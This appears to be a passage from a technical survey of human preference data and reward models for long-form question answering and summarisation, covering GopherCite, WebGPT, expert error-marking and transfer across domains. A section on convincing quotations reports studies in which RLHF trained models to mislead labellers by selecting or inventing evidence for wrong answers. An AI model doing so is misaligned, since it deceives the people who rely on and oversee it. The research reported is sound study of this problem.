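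| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 75% | 67% |
| Human answers from the dataset | 83% | – |

Selection again brought large gains. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points at 90% confidence, which is too large to tell whether reinforcement learning adds anything to selection.

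Labellers preferred GopherCite's answers to the human answers 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 43% of the time on ELI5, where the human answers came from Reddit. The ELI5 figure is well below WebGPT's 69%, but Menick and colleagues used only Reddit answers that linked to a source, which tend to be better than average.

GopherCite can also decline to answer when the reward model's score falls below a threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of questions, about 90% of its answers to Natural Questions were plausible and supported, as were about 80% on ELI5. The cost is that it withholds some good answers. If 80% of all answers are good, and 90% of the 70% it attempts, then the share of good answers among those it withholds is:

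$$\frac{0.80 - 0.70 \times 0.90}{0.30} \approx 0.57$$

The same calculation for ELI5 gives about 37%. Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

A single threshold works only if scores mean the same thing across questions, which comparisons alone can't ensure. The threshold worked here, perhaps because the reward model was also trained to predict whether each answer was plausible and supported, and those labels don't depend on the answer it was compared with.

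### Supported but false

On TruthfulQA, labellers marked 59% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported. Other labellers, who could see lists of correct and incorrect answers, judged only 22% of the same answers to be true. At least 37% of the answers were therefore plausible, supported and false. The original Gopher, without quotations, was truthful 31% of the time, partly because it gave more uninformative answers.

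When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also claimed that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Labellers' comments suggest they knew these claims weren't literally true, but the instructions didn't cover slogans or fiction.

Clearer instructions would solve only part of the problem. If no web page says that Red Bull does not give people wings, no quotation can support a true answer. Menick and colleagues point out that some other true claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, are hard to support with a short quotation. WebGPT's labellers could accept common knowledge as support, and they also rated the trustworthiness of sources. Both may have contributed to WebGPT's much higher score on TruthfulQA, but the underlying models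 and answer formats differed too.

### Choosing convincing quotations

A more serious objection is that training rewards quotations that convince labellers, even when the quotations misrepresent the evidence. Suppose ten studies have tested a treatment and only one found a benefit. By quoting that one study, a model can make it look well established that the treatment works, and a labeller who sees only the quotation has no reason to mark the answer down. This requires no intent to deceive, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection will both favour one-sided quotations if they score higher.

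Both teams raise this objection themselves. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question. They took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote three questions about each: one sceptical, one neutral and one phrased as if the belief were true, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" WebGPT seemed to give inaccurate answers more often to the third kind, but the team considered 60 questions too few for a firm conclusion.

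The main remedy both papers suggest is debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim. In the treatment example, an opposing model could quote the nine other studies. Debate could also help with claims that no single quotation can prove. The claim about presidents, for example, would stand unless the opponent found a counterexample. Neither team tested debate. Menick and colleagues also describe quotations as one tool among several and say that contentious claims will need more than technical research.

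Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provide more direct evidence for the objection. They had a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for its choice. Labellers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The team then optimised the model against a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments.

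Labellers accepted the model's answers 6 percentage points more often after it was trained, although it was barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, labellers accepted 65% of its answers after training, up from 41%. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than chance. The model learned to defend wrong answers by selecting favourable evidence or inventing it. Training with a second reward model, based on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site, had a similar effect.

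GopherCite's rule that quotations must be word for word would have prevented the fabrications, but not the selective quoting. WebGPT's labellers also spent about ten minutes on each comparison, so they may have been harder to mislead. But they judged passages that the model had chosen, whereas Wen and colleagues' labellers could read the whole passage.

### Whether citations mislead people

Citations can also increase trust in an answer even when people don't read them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted its answers. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five links, either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than when they were relevant. Five links raised trust no more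 than one did. Participants checked the links, by hovering over them, for only about 10% of the answers that had any. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a similar result from a randomised experiment with a representative sample of US adults. Even wrong or made-up links and citations increased trust in AI search results. Neither experiment tested trained labellers, whose job is to read the quotations. But WebGPT's labellers could skip the detailed checks in most comparisons, and a hurried labeller may behave much like these participants.

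People's votes also tended to favour answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two AI search systems. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The researchers added the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations to a Bradley-Terry model, which gave coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 respectively. An answer with one more unit of either kind on the paper's normalised scale, and otherwise equal, would win about 57% of the time. These are correlations, so the extra citations may not have caused the votes, but a reward model trained on them could learn to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

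*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that answers from early AI search engines seemed less useful when their citations were more accurate. It suggests that this was because the systems often copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less helpful. Labellers who judge only usefulness could therefore penalise accurate citation.

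Labellers who can read the sources seem to be more discerning. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 preferences between answers to scientific questions, given by researchers with access to the cited papers. The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Miroyan and colleagues' finding that users prefer answers that cite more sources. Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant, so extra citations in their analysis were largely repeated references to the same papers.

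In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, people with PhD-level training penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches was associated with a 10-point lower chance of winning. Four language models that judged the same answers without access to the sources showed no comparable penalty. Hou and colleagues recommend giving labellers explicit criteria for citations and tools that show the relevant passages, and giving language-model judges access to the cited documents.

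## Long answers judged by experts and marked error by error

WebGPT's labellers could check an answer against its quotations, but they could not easily notice what the quotations left out. Subject experts should be better at spotting such omissions. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts to choose between answers and explain each choice. Other teams asked labellers to mark the errors in an answer, either instead of choosing between two answers or in addition to it.

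### Experts in seven fields

Thirty-five candidates from Upwork took a paid trial, and 13 qualified and agreed to continue. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. They judged 140 pairs of answers to recent Reddit questions. Of these, 75 paired a GPT-3 answer with a popular answer by a Reddit user, and the other 65 paired a popular human answer with one that had fewer upvotes.

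Averaged across fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer to a human one 62% of the time. When comparing two human answers, they preferred the more popular one equally often. They chose GPT-3's answer over the human one in 90% of comparisons in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were the longest and most complex.

Four fields had more than one expert. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, but each field had only 20 questions. Two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for WebGPT's labellers. Some of the experts' pairs were probably easier to judge, since the experts agreed more often when both answers were written by humans.

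Xu and colleagues then read 50 explanations from the experts and 50 from WebGPT's labellers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs, and the labellers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the labellers'. On a question about why people go bald on top, for example, an expert preferred the answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes, and added that both answers had missed genetics. WebGPT's labellers were more likely to cite conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding decided the most choices in both groups.

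These differences may come as much from the forms as from expertise. The experts' form called for comments on factual errors and on whether each answer covered every part of the question, but it didn't mention conciseness or specificity. WebGPT's labellers could skip the explanation, and theirs averaged 46 words compared with the experts' 174, so they had less room for a second or third reason. The two groups also judged different questions. A fair test would give both groups the same pairs and form.

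WebGPT's comparisons did not help much in predicting the experts' choices. The better of two models trained on the comparisons matched 69% of the experts' choices, while always picking the longer answer matched 68%.

### What expert comparisons cost

The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. At that pace, a dataset as large as the 2020 summarisation training set would take:

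$$64{,}832 \times 0.25 \text{ hours} \approx 16{,}200 \text{ hours} \quad\text{to}\quad 64{,}832 \times 0.5 \text{ hours} \approx 32{,}400 \text{ hours}$$

That is roughly 10 to 20 years of full-time work for one person. It would cost about $211,000 at the $3.25 per question that Xu and colleagues paid, but that rate comes to only $6.50 to $13 an hour. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid their experts an average of $31 an hour, which would raise the cost to between $500,000 and $1 million. Leaving out the written explanations would reduce the cost somewhat. WebGPT's comparisons took ten minutes each, even though its labellers also had quotations to read.

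One way to avoid the cost is to get the knowledge from documents. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, had a language model write a question about a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They assumed the answer written with the document was better, which gave them 27,000 training pairs without any labellers. On new pairs made the same way, four existing reward models picked the assumed winner only 49% to 54% of the time. A reward model trained on the 27,000 pairs to look up evidence before judging scored 91%.

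That high score doesn't show that the model agrees with experts, because it may partly have learned to recognise how a text was produced, as with the Fudan team's book translations. On a general test of reward models, the model scored 78%, slightly below a competitor trained without these pairs.

### Marking errors in one answer

A choice between two paragraphs doesn't tell the reward model which sentence made the difference. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested a more detailed kind of label. They built a dataset called QA-Feedback from ambiguous factual questions, each with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. They first fine-tuned a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers. Labellers then marked the errors in its answers to about 3,350 other questions. There were three types of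 error, and each label covered a different length of text:

- Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The label covers a sub-sentence, which runs from one comma, semicolon or sentence boundary to the next.
- False or unverifiable facts, judged against the passages. The label covers a sentence. Labellers didn't check facts in text that they had already marked as irrelevant.
- Missing information. The label covers the whole answer. Labellers also pointed out the passage sentences that contained the missing information.

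They then rewrote the answer to correct everything they had marked.

The team chose these lengths based on how often labellers agreed. Two labellers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence contained the first type of error. They agreed on 92% of sentences for factual errors and on 85% of answers for missing information. Information was missing from 75% of the answers, and agreement on this error was 0.60 after correcting for chance. The corrected figure for irrelevance was about 0.66, compared with 0.54 between labellers and researchers on Reddit summaries.

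The study's main strength is that the same 15 labellers also gave ordinary preferences on the same task. For each question, they compared four answers from the model in all six pairs, with ties allowed. Making these six comparisons took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as marking and correcting one answer, so each set of labels took around 335 hours. Writing an answer from scratch had taken the makers of the original dataset about 15 minutes.

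### Three reward models

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The first gives +1 to each sub-sentence it classifies as free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and −1 to any other. The second scores each sentence in the same way for factual errors, with the passages as input. The third gives the whole answer a score for completeness. The team trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of sampled answers. They ranked these answers by how well each covered the passage sentences used in the labeller's corrected version, without asking labellers to compare them.

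During reinforcement learning, each token $y_t$ receives this reward:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of that segment. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else, so each score arrives as soon as its segment is complete. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual per-token KL penalty.

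The paper illustrates this with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the false claim. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for being correct, and the whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. An ordinary reward model would give only one score at the end, −0.35 in this example, and the policy would need many more examples to learn that the error was in the first sentence.

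The weights also affect the length of answers. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas gains 0.5 for its facts and loses 0.3 for relevance, so including it adds 0.2 to the reward. With a relevance weight of 0.4 it adds only 0.1, and with a weight of 0.2 it adds 0.3. The trained policies behaved as this predicts, and their answers were 46% longer on average at a weight of 0.2 than at 0.4. When the team removed the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages, the same safe strategy that the 2019 summarisation models had used. Without the factual model, the policy gave short, direct answers and often made things up.

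### Error marks against preferences

On 200 test questions, the labellers preferred the policy trained on error marks 61 times (30.5%) and the one trained on preferences 49 times (24.5%), with ties on the remaining 45%. That difference could easily be chance. On completeness alone, the error-mark policy won 39 times and lost 19, which is unlikely to be chance. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. Training on preferences reduced factual errors too, but produced more irrelevant text than the SFT model had.

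Each policy should have done better on the measure that resembled its training data. The error-mark policy had learned to avoid the errors that labellers counted, so its lead on error counts is less surprising than its overall result, where the preference policy should have done better but didn't.

A weak reward model may have held back the preference policy. It matched the labellers on only 57% of held-out pairs, while the three error models were right 70% to 78% of the time on their own labels. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that judgments of whole answers are more ambiguous. But all these reward models were small, and the candidate answers all came from the same policy, so many were probably similar. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model from the same base model on WebGPT's comparisons and got only about 60% on held-out pairs, well below the rate at which WebGPT's labellers agreed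 with each other. A larger reward model might therefore have learned more from the preferences, but none of the work described here repeats the comparison with one.

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on toxic text that comes closer to isolating the benefit of giving rewards earlier. An automatic toxicity scorer supplied all the rewards. One policy received a score for the finished text, and the other received the change in toxicity after each sentence. Those changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant, so both policies had the same goal. The sentence-by-sentence policy ended with a toxicity score of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the other and 0.192 before training. The KL penalty was weaker for the sentence-by-sentence policy, which may account for part of the gain.

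Error marking is harder to adapt to a new task than preference labelling. A labeller can choose the better of two translations or poems without a list of error types, but before anyone can mark errors, someone has to define the types and decide how much text each label should cover. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of work. Their factual labels also depended on passages containing the answer, which most questions don't come with.

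### Experts who mark errors

For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired three experts in each of seven fields to compare GPT-4's answers to 698 questions with the most upvoted answers on Reddit. The experts chose the better answer, marked about 1,800 passages containing errors and explained what was wrong. The five error categories included false assumptions in the question and unhelpful examples or links.

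The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. In history, where experts had mostly rejected GPT-3, they chose GPT-4 91% of the time. The error marks showed that both human and model answers tended to be accurate and relevant but incomplete. The preferences could not show this because they only recorded which answer an expert chose.

Krippendorff's alpha for the preferences ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law and averaged 0.36. Sachdeva and colleagues calculated it on about 15% of the questions, or roughly 14 per field, so the values for single fields are very uncertain. Alpha is also sensitive to skewed choices, and the experts heavily favoured GPT-4. Still, these results give little sign that expertise and careful marking lead people to the same overall choice.

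The team used the marks for revision instead of reinforcement learning. They trained a model to find sentences that left out information and explain what was missing, then had a language model rewrite the answer using this feedback. People preferred the rewritten answers to the originals 84% of the time.

### Learning criteria for research reports

AI research systems now search for sources and write long reports, which are even harder to compare. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to get detailed feedback from plain preferences. They hired 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare 5,651 pairs of reports. Three judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. The team had removed the weaker reports beforehand, so most pairs were fairly close in quality.

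They used these choices to train a rubric generator, a language model that reads a question and writes a weighted list of criteria for judging reports on it. A second language model rates a report on each criterion, and the report's score is the weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is the rating on criterion $k$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose the generator, which writes the criteria so that experts don't have to, produces a rubric that gives coverage a weight of 3 and readability a weight of 1. A report rated 0.8 on coverage and 0.4 on readability scores 0.70, and one rated 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.675. The generator earns +1 if the experts preferred the first report and −1 if they preferred the second. It also earns a smaller reward for rubrics that a language model rates as sensible, and loses a point for invalid formatting.

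On held-out pairs, the trained generator's rubrics matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by GPT-5 without this training and 48.8% for a fixed set of general criteria written by people, which is no better than guessing. With about 565 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

Lv and colleagues then trained a report-writing system with different rubrics as its reward. Its score on a public benchmark rose from 41.8 to 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and to 49.3 with the trained generator's rubrics. But language models scored the reports both during training and on the benchmark, and nobody asked the experts whether they preferred the new reports.

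### One preference, several qualities

The rubric generator has to infer from a single choice which qualities mattered to the experts. Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, tested how much can be learned from such choices. Five experts ranked sets of three reports by overall quality. In a smaller part of the study, they also rated each report's coverage and relevance and checked its citations. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Unlike in QA-Feedback, adding the detailed labels nearly doubled the time, to 90 minutes.

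The researchers compared both kinds of judgment with a language model's scores for the same qualities. The table shows how often the experts and the model agreed on which of two reports was better, or agreed that the two reports were tied. The experts wrote the questions for this part of the study.

| Quality scored by the model | Agreement with experts' overall ranking | Agreement with experts' ratings of that quality |
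|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 23% | 55% |
| Coverage | 25% | 60% |
| Citations support the claims | 49% | 51% |
| Claims have full support | 49% | 53% |

Random guessing among the three possible outcomes would give about 33%. The overall rankings were therefore almost no guide to the model's scores for relevance or coverage, although the experts' own ratings of those qualities matched its scores fairly well. These figures are imprecise because they come from 75 pairs, but the gaps for relevance and coverage are too large to be noise.

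Experts also weighed the qualities differently. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and support for claims. A reward model trained on both experts' choices would learn an average that might not match either expert's preferences.

The model's overall scores agreed with the experts' rankings more closely for systems (Kendall's tau of 0.40) than for single reports (0.25). Translation metrics showed the same pattern. In both cases this is a drawback for training, which depends on comparing individual outputs.

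In the main part of the study, two experts gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs, when one choosing a tie and the other a winner counted as a disagreement. The paper states that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. This is impossible, because even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. The 82.9% figure fits full credit for these cases. If that is how it was calculated, half credit would give about 69%, and the experts reached opposite verdicts on about 17% of pairs.

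*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a tool that collects both kinds of data at once. Users choose between two reports and can also mark passages, or steps in the system's research, as good or bad.

### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance.

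Nobody else's taste was involved, so even a reward model built for one person could not match all of that person's choices. How close it could get depends on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. Suppose someone prefers answer A with probability $q$ each time, and the two judgments are independent. The chance of choosing the same answer twice is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

and the best possible reward model, which always picks the likelier answer, is right with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. If every pair had a favourite that the person chose 80% of the time, repeat agreement would be $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the best reward model would be right 80% of the time. But if the person were certain about 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, repeat agreement would also be 68%, and no reward model could do better than 68%. Other mixtures fall in between, so the ceiling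 is somewhere from 68% to 80%.

The paper's own reward model reached 72.8% on strong preferences, the only kind on which it was tested. Under these assumptions, the ceiling is between 73.9%, the repeat rate for strong preferences, and about 85%, so the model might have between 1 and 12 points left to gain. The paper describes the model as approaching the lower figure. The repeat rate has a standard error of about 6 points. It would be too high if people remembered their first choice, and too low if they switched from a preference to a tie, which counted as inconsistent.

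Slight preferences are unstable, which is a reason to leave them out of a test set, but not necessarily out of training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of data with the weakest preferences, by its own measure, made a reward model less accurate, but it classed many of those labels as wrong, and reversing them improved the model. A person who calls one answer slightly better has usually not made a mistake, and Stiennon and colleagues found that such low-confidence labels still helped.

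Lv and colleagues similarly treat the rate at which their experts agreed with each other, 71.4% of pairs, as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy. Their rubric generator reached 65.7%, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But they tested it against the majority vote of three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's choice. If the experts were equally consistent on every pair, each would side with the general preference about 83% of the time, and the majority of three would do so 92% of the time. The upper bound could therefore be anywhere from 71% to 92%.

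Three votes per pair can't narrow this range, because every mixture of clear and ambiguous pairs with the same agreement rate produces the same share of unanimous votes. A fourth vote would help distinguish these mixtures, since toss-ups would often split two to two, while occasional mistakes on clear pairs would mostly produce three-to-one splits. Collecting extra votes on a few hundred test pairs would cost far less than enlarging the training set, and would show whether a larger training set could still improve the measured accuracy.

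## From Reddit posts to news, and from one forum to another

Expert comparisons of long answers are expensive, so developers want to reuse existing preference data. The simplest way is to apply it to the same task in a new domain.

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their Reddit summarisers worked on news by running them, without further training, on articles from CNN/DailyMail. The reference summaries in this dataset are bullet-point highlights from the two news sites. The policy trained on Reddit wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news. This made direct comparisons difficult, so labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7.

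| Source of the summary | Average rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| No fine-tuning, examples in the prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| RLHF on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| SFT on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| References | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5 (a larger Google model), SFT on news | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The first four rows are for models with 6.7 billion parameters. The RLHF policy came within 0.15 points of the model fine-tuned on news, although its input was limited to the first 512 tokens of an article, compared with 1,999 for the other model. The model trained only with SFT on Reddit posts scored slightly below one with no fine-tuning, so the RLHF policy's improvement came from the preference training.

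Length explains some of the remaining difference. For each model, the team estimated how much an extra 100 characters added to the rating. The figure was 0.37 points for the model fine-tuned on news, so at 175 characters it would score about 5.40 − 1.25 × 0.37 = 4.94, below the Reddit policy. The same calculation would give the Reddit policy 6.3 at 300 characters, but that estimate is much less reliable, because the lengths of the policy's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters and almost none were near 300.

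### Weak references

Labellers rated the article's first three sentences well above the references, so coming close to the references is a modest achievement. These sentences were longer, but even at equal length they would have scored an estimated 5.68, slightly more than the references.

The researchers checked whether the labellers had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers had rated the article's first three sentences at least three points higher than the reference highlights. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

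One article was about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary says the robots are made from old car parts and names the artist who made them, but doesn't mention the company or the event. It got a 3, while the Reddit policy's single sentence about the company hiring the robots got a 5.

The labellers also had different instructions for news. They were to give less weight to whether a summary matched the article's intent, and less weight to fluency because the highlights had started as bullet points. The reward model was trained on labels made under the old instructions, so it could not have learned these changes.

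### The reward model on news

On pairs of news summaries from the model fine-tuned on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%, with a standard error of 4.3 points). On Reddit pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, the reward model had agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time, and labellers had agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Agreement on news was therefore about three points lower for the reward model and about four points lower between labellers. The team sampled the news summaries with less randomness, which makes the two summaries in a pair more alike and may explain part of the drop.

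Always choosing the longer summary would have matched labellers' preferences 62.4% of the time on news and 56.9% on Reddit. The reward model beat this rule by 13 percentage points on Reddit but by only 4 on news, so its scores on news may have mostly reflected length.

The paper's other agreement rates make this unlikely. The reward model chose the longer news summary 64.7% of the time. If a liking for length was all it had in common with the labellers, they would have agreed on

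$$0.647 \times 0.624 + 0.353 \times 0.376 \approx 0.54$$

of the pairs, well below the actual 66.5%. On about 40 pairs that at least three people had judged, the reward model matched the group's choice 80% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the length rule.

(The main text gives 62.4% as the agreement rate for the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. The appendix gives 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length, so the main text probably has the wrong figure.)

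Nobody trained a policy on news articles against this reward model, so we don't know whether its scores would have held up under optimisation.

### The same test with DPO

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the news test in 2023. They used the Reddit comparisons to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, once with DPO and once with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in 2020). GPT-4 chose between each model's summary and the reference summary. On Reddit, the win rate was about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. On news, the rates were 36% and 26%, and they fell to 31% and 23% when sampling was slightly more random.

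The 2020 ratings and these win rates measure different things, so the results don't necessarily show a failure to transfer. An average rating 0.3 points below the references doesn't correspond to any particular win rate. If the reference is slightly better in most pairs, a policy can lose most comparisons and still have a similar average. The 2020 labellers were people with detailed instructions for news, while GPT-4 had a short prompt asking for a precise and concise summary of the most important points. The two teams also started from different models.

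Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's, but only on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, yet its win rates could still differ a lot from theirs. In one comparison, people preferred the SFT model's summary to the PPO model's 43% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 32% of the time.

The news test also had no result for the SFT model, so it doesn't show whether preference training helped on news. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its method scores pairs of outputs with a reward model, then trains the language model so that the difference between the outputs' log-probabilities, measured relative to the starting model, is proportional to the difference between their scores. After training on Reddit data alone, the model's news summaries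 won 80% of comparisons with the SFT model's and lost 13%. Against a DPO model's summaries, they won 54% and lost 38%. Preference training on Reddit improved news summaries here as well, but the paper did not compare any model's summaries with the references.

### Three shifts within a task

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran a much broader set of tests. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and moved each from a source domain to a target domain in three ways:

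- From summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, using the 2020 comparisons.
- From engineering questions to cooking questions, using two Reddit forums and preferences inferred from users' votes.
- From requests for help with cybercrime to requests involving violence and physical harm, using labels for which of two replies is safer.

The task is still summarisation in all three, as it was in the earlier news tests, so none of these experiments shows whether comparisons of summaries can help a model translate or answer questions.

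The team compared DPO and PPO with three other methods. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output, so it doesn't require paired outputs. ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) combines SFT and preference training in a single loss, much like the method that Xu and colleagues designed for translation. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for each input and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

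OpenAI's GPT-5-nano judged summaries and answers by choosing between the model's output and a reference. The reference for a question was the answer that forum users had preferred. For harmful requests, the team measured how many replies passed an automated moderation filter.

These are some of the win rates for Llama on summaries:

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
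| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT on Reddit, then PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT on Reddit, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT on both | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| SFT on both, then DPO on Reddit | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.2 |
| SFT on news, then DPO on Reddit | 67.8% | 56.8% | 11.0 |

The gap between Reddit and news was more than eight times as large for DPO as for GRPO, but only because DPO did so much better on Reddit. The two models did about equally well on news, at 58% and 59%. Compared with SFT on Reddit, DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so roughly three quarters of the improvement carried over. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the gaps that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed set of outputs, transfer badly.

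Other results fit the paper's conclusion better. Without the SFT stage, DPO still reached 85% on Reddit but only 38% on news. KTO and ORPO, when trained only on Reddit, scored between 35% and 51% on news. The PPO result is hard to interpret because training on Reddit comparisons made the model worse on Reddit and much better on news. The paper gives one result per configuration and no margins of error.

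### Adding examples from the new domain

A developer who has no comparisons in the target domain may still have reference outputs to train on. For Llama, adding news references to the SFT data raised the news win rate from 36% to 57%, about the same as using DPO on Reddit comparisons without news data. Doing both gave 68.5%, so the references and the comparisons each contributed, and the Reddit win rate fell by only two points. With PPO and GRPO, adding the news references changed the news win rate by at most two points.

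Using both Reddit and news references worked better than replacing the Reddit references with news references. A model trained with SFT on news and then DPO on Reddit comparisons scored 57% on news. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit between those two stages raised the news score to 66% and the Reddit score from 68% to 92%. One explanation is that the model has to be able to write Reddit summaries before it can learn much from comparisons of them.

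But this doesn't explain the effect of training order. After SFT on news and then on Reddit, the model scored 56% on news. In the reverse order, it scored 35%, no better than a model that had not been trained on any news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training on news last made the model lose skills it had learned on Reddit. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 55% that a model scored after SFT on news alone.

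OLMo's results seem to support mixed SFT even more strongly, probably because its DPO run on Reddit data alone failed to learn from the comparisons. That run scored about 41% on both Reddit and news. Adding news references to the SFT stage raised the news score to 67% and the Reddit score to 88%, and news summaries are unlikely to have taught the model that much about Reddit posts. The first run still had almost no gap between its Reddit and news scores, so a small gap is not enough to show that a method transfers well.

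### Cooking questions and harmful requests

For forum questions, the gaps were small, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that helpfulness depends little on the domain. However, training produced hardly any improvement that could transfer. On cooking questions, Llama won 61% of comparisons before any training and between 61% and 62% after DPO on engineering questions. Even on engineering questions, DPO beat SFT by at most three points.

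The training data affected how the models wrote. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey are there to flavour it. The model trained on engineering questions wrote mainly about fat dripping into the oven, smoke and the risk of fire. A model also trained on cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. The judge often rated such answers as similarly helpful, so a developer wouldn't learn from win rates that a cooking assistant focused on engineering concerns.

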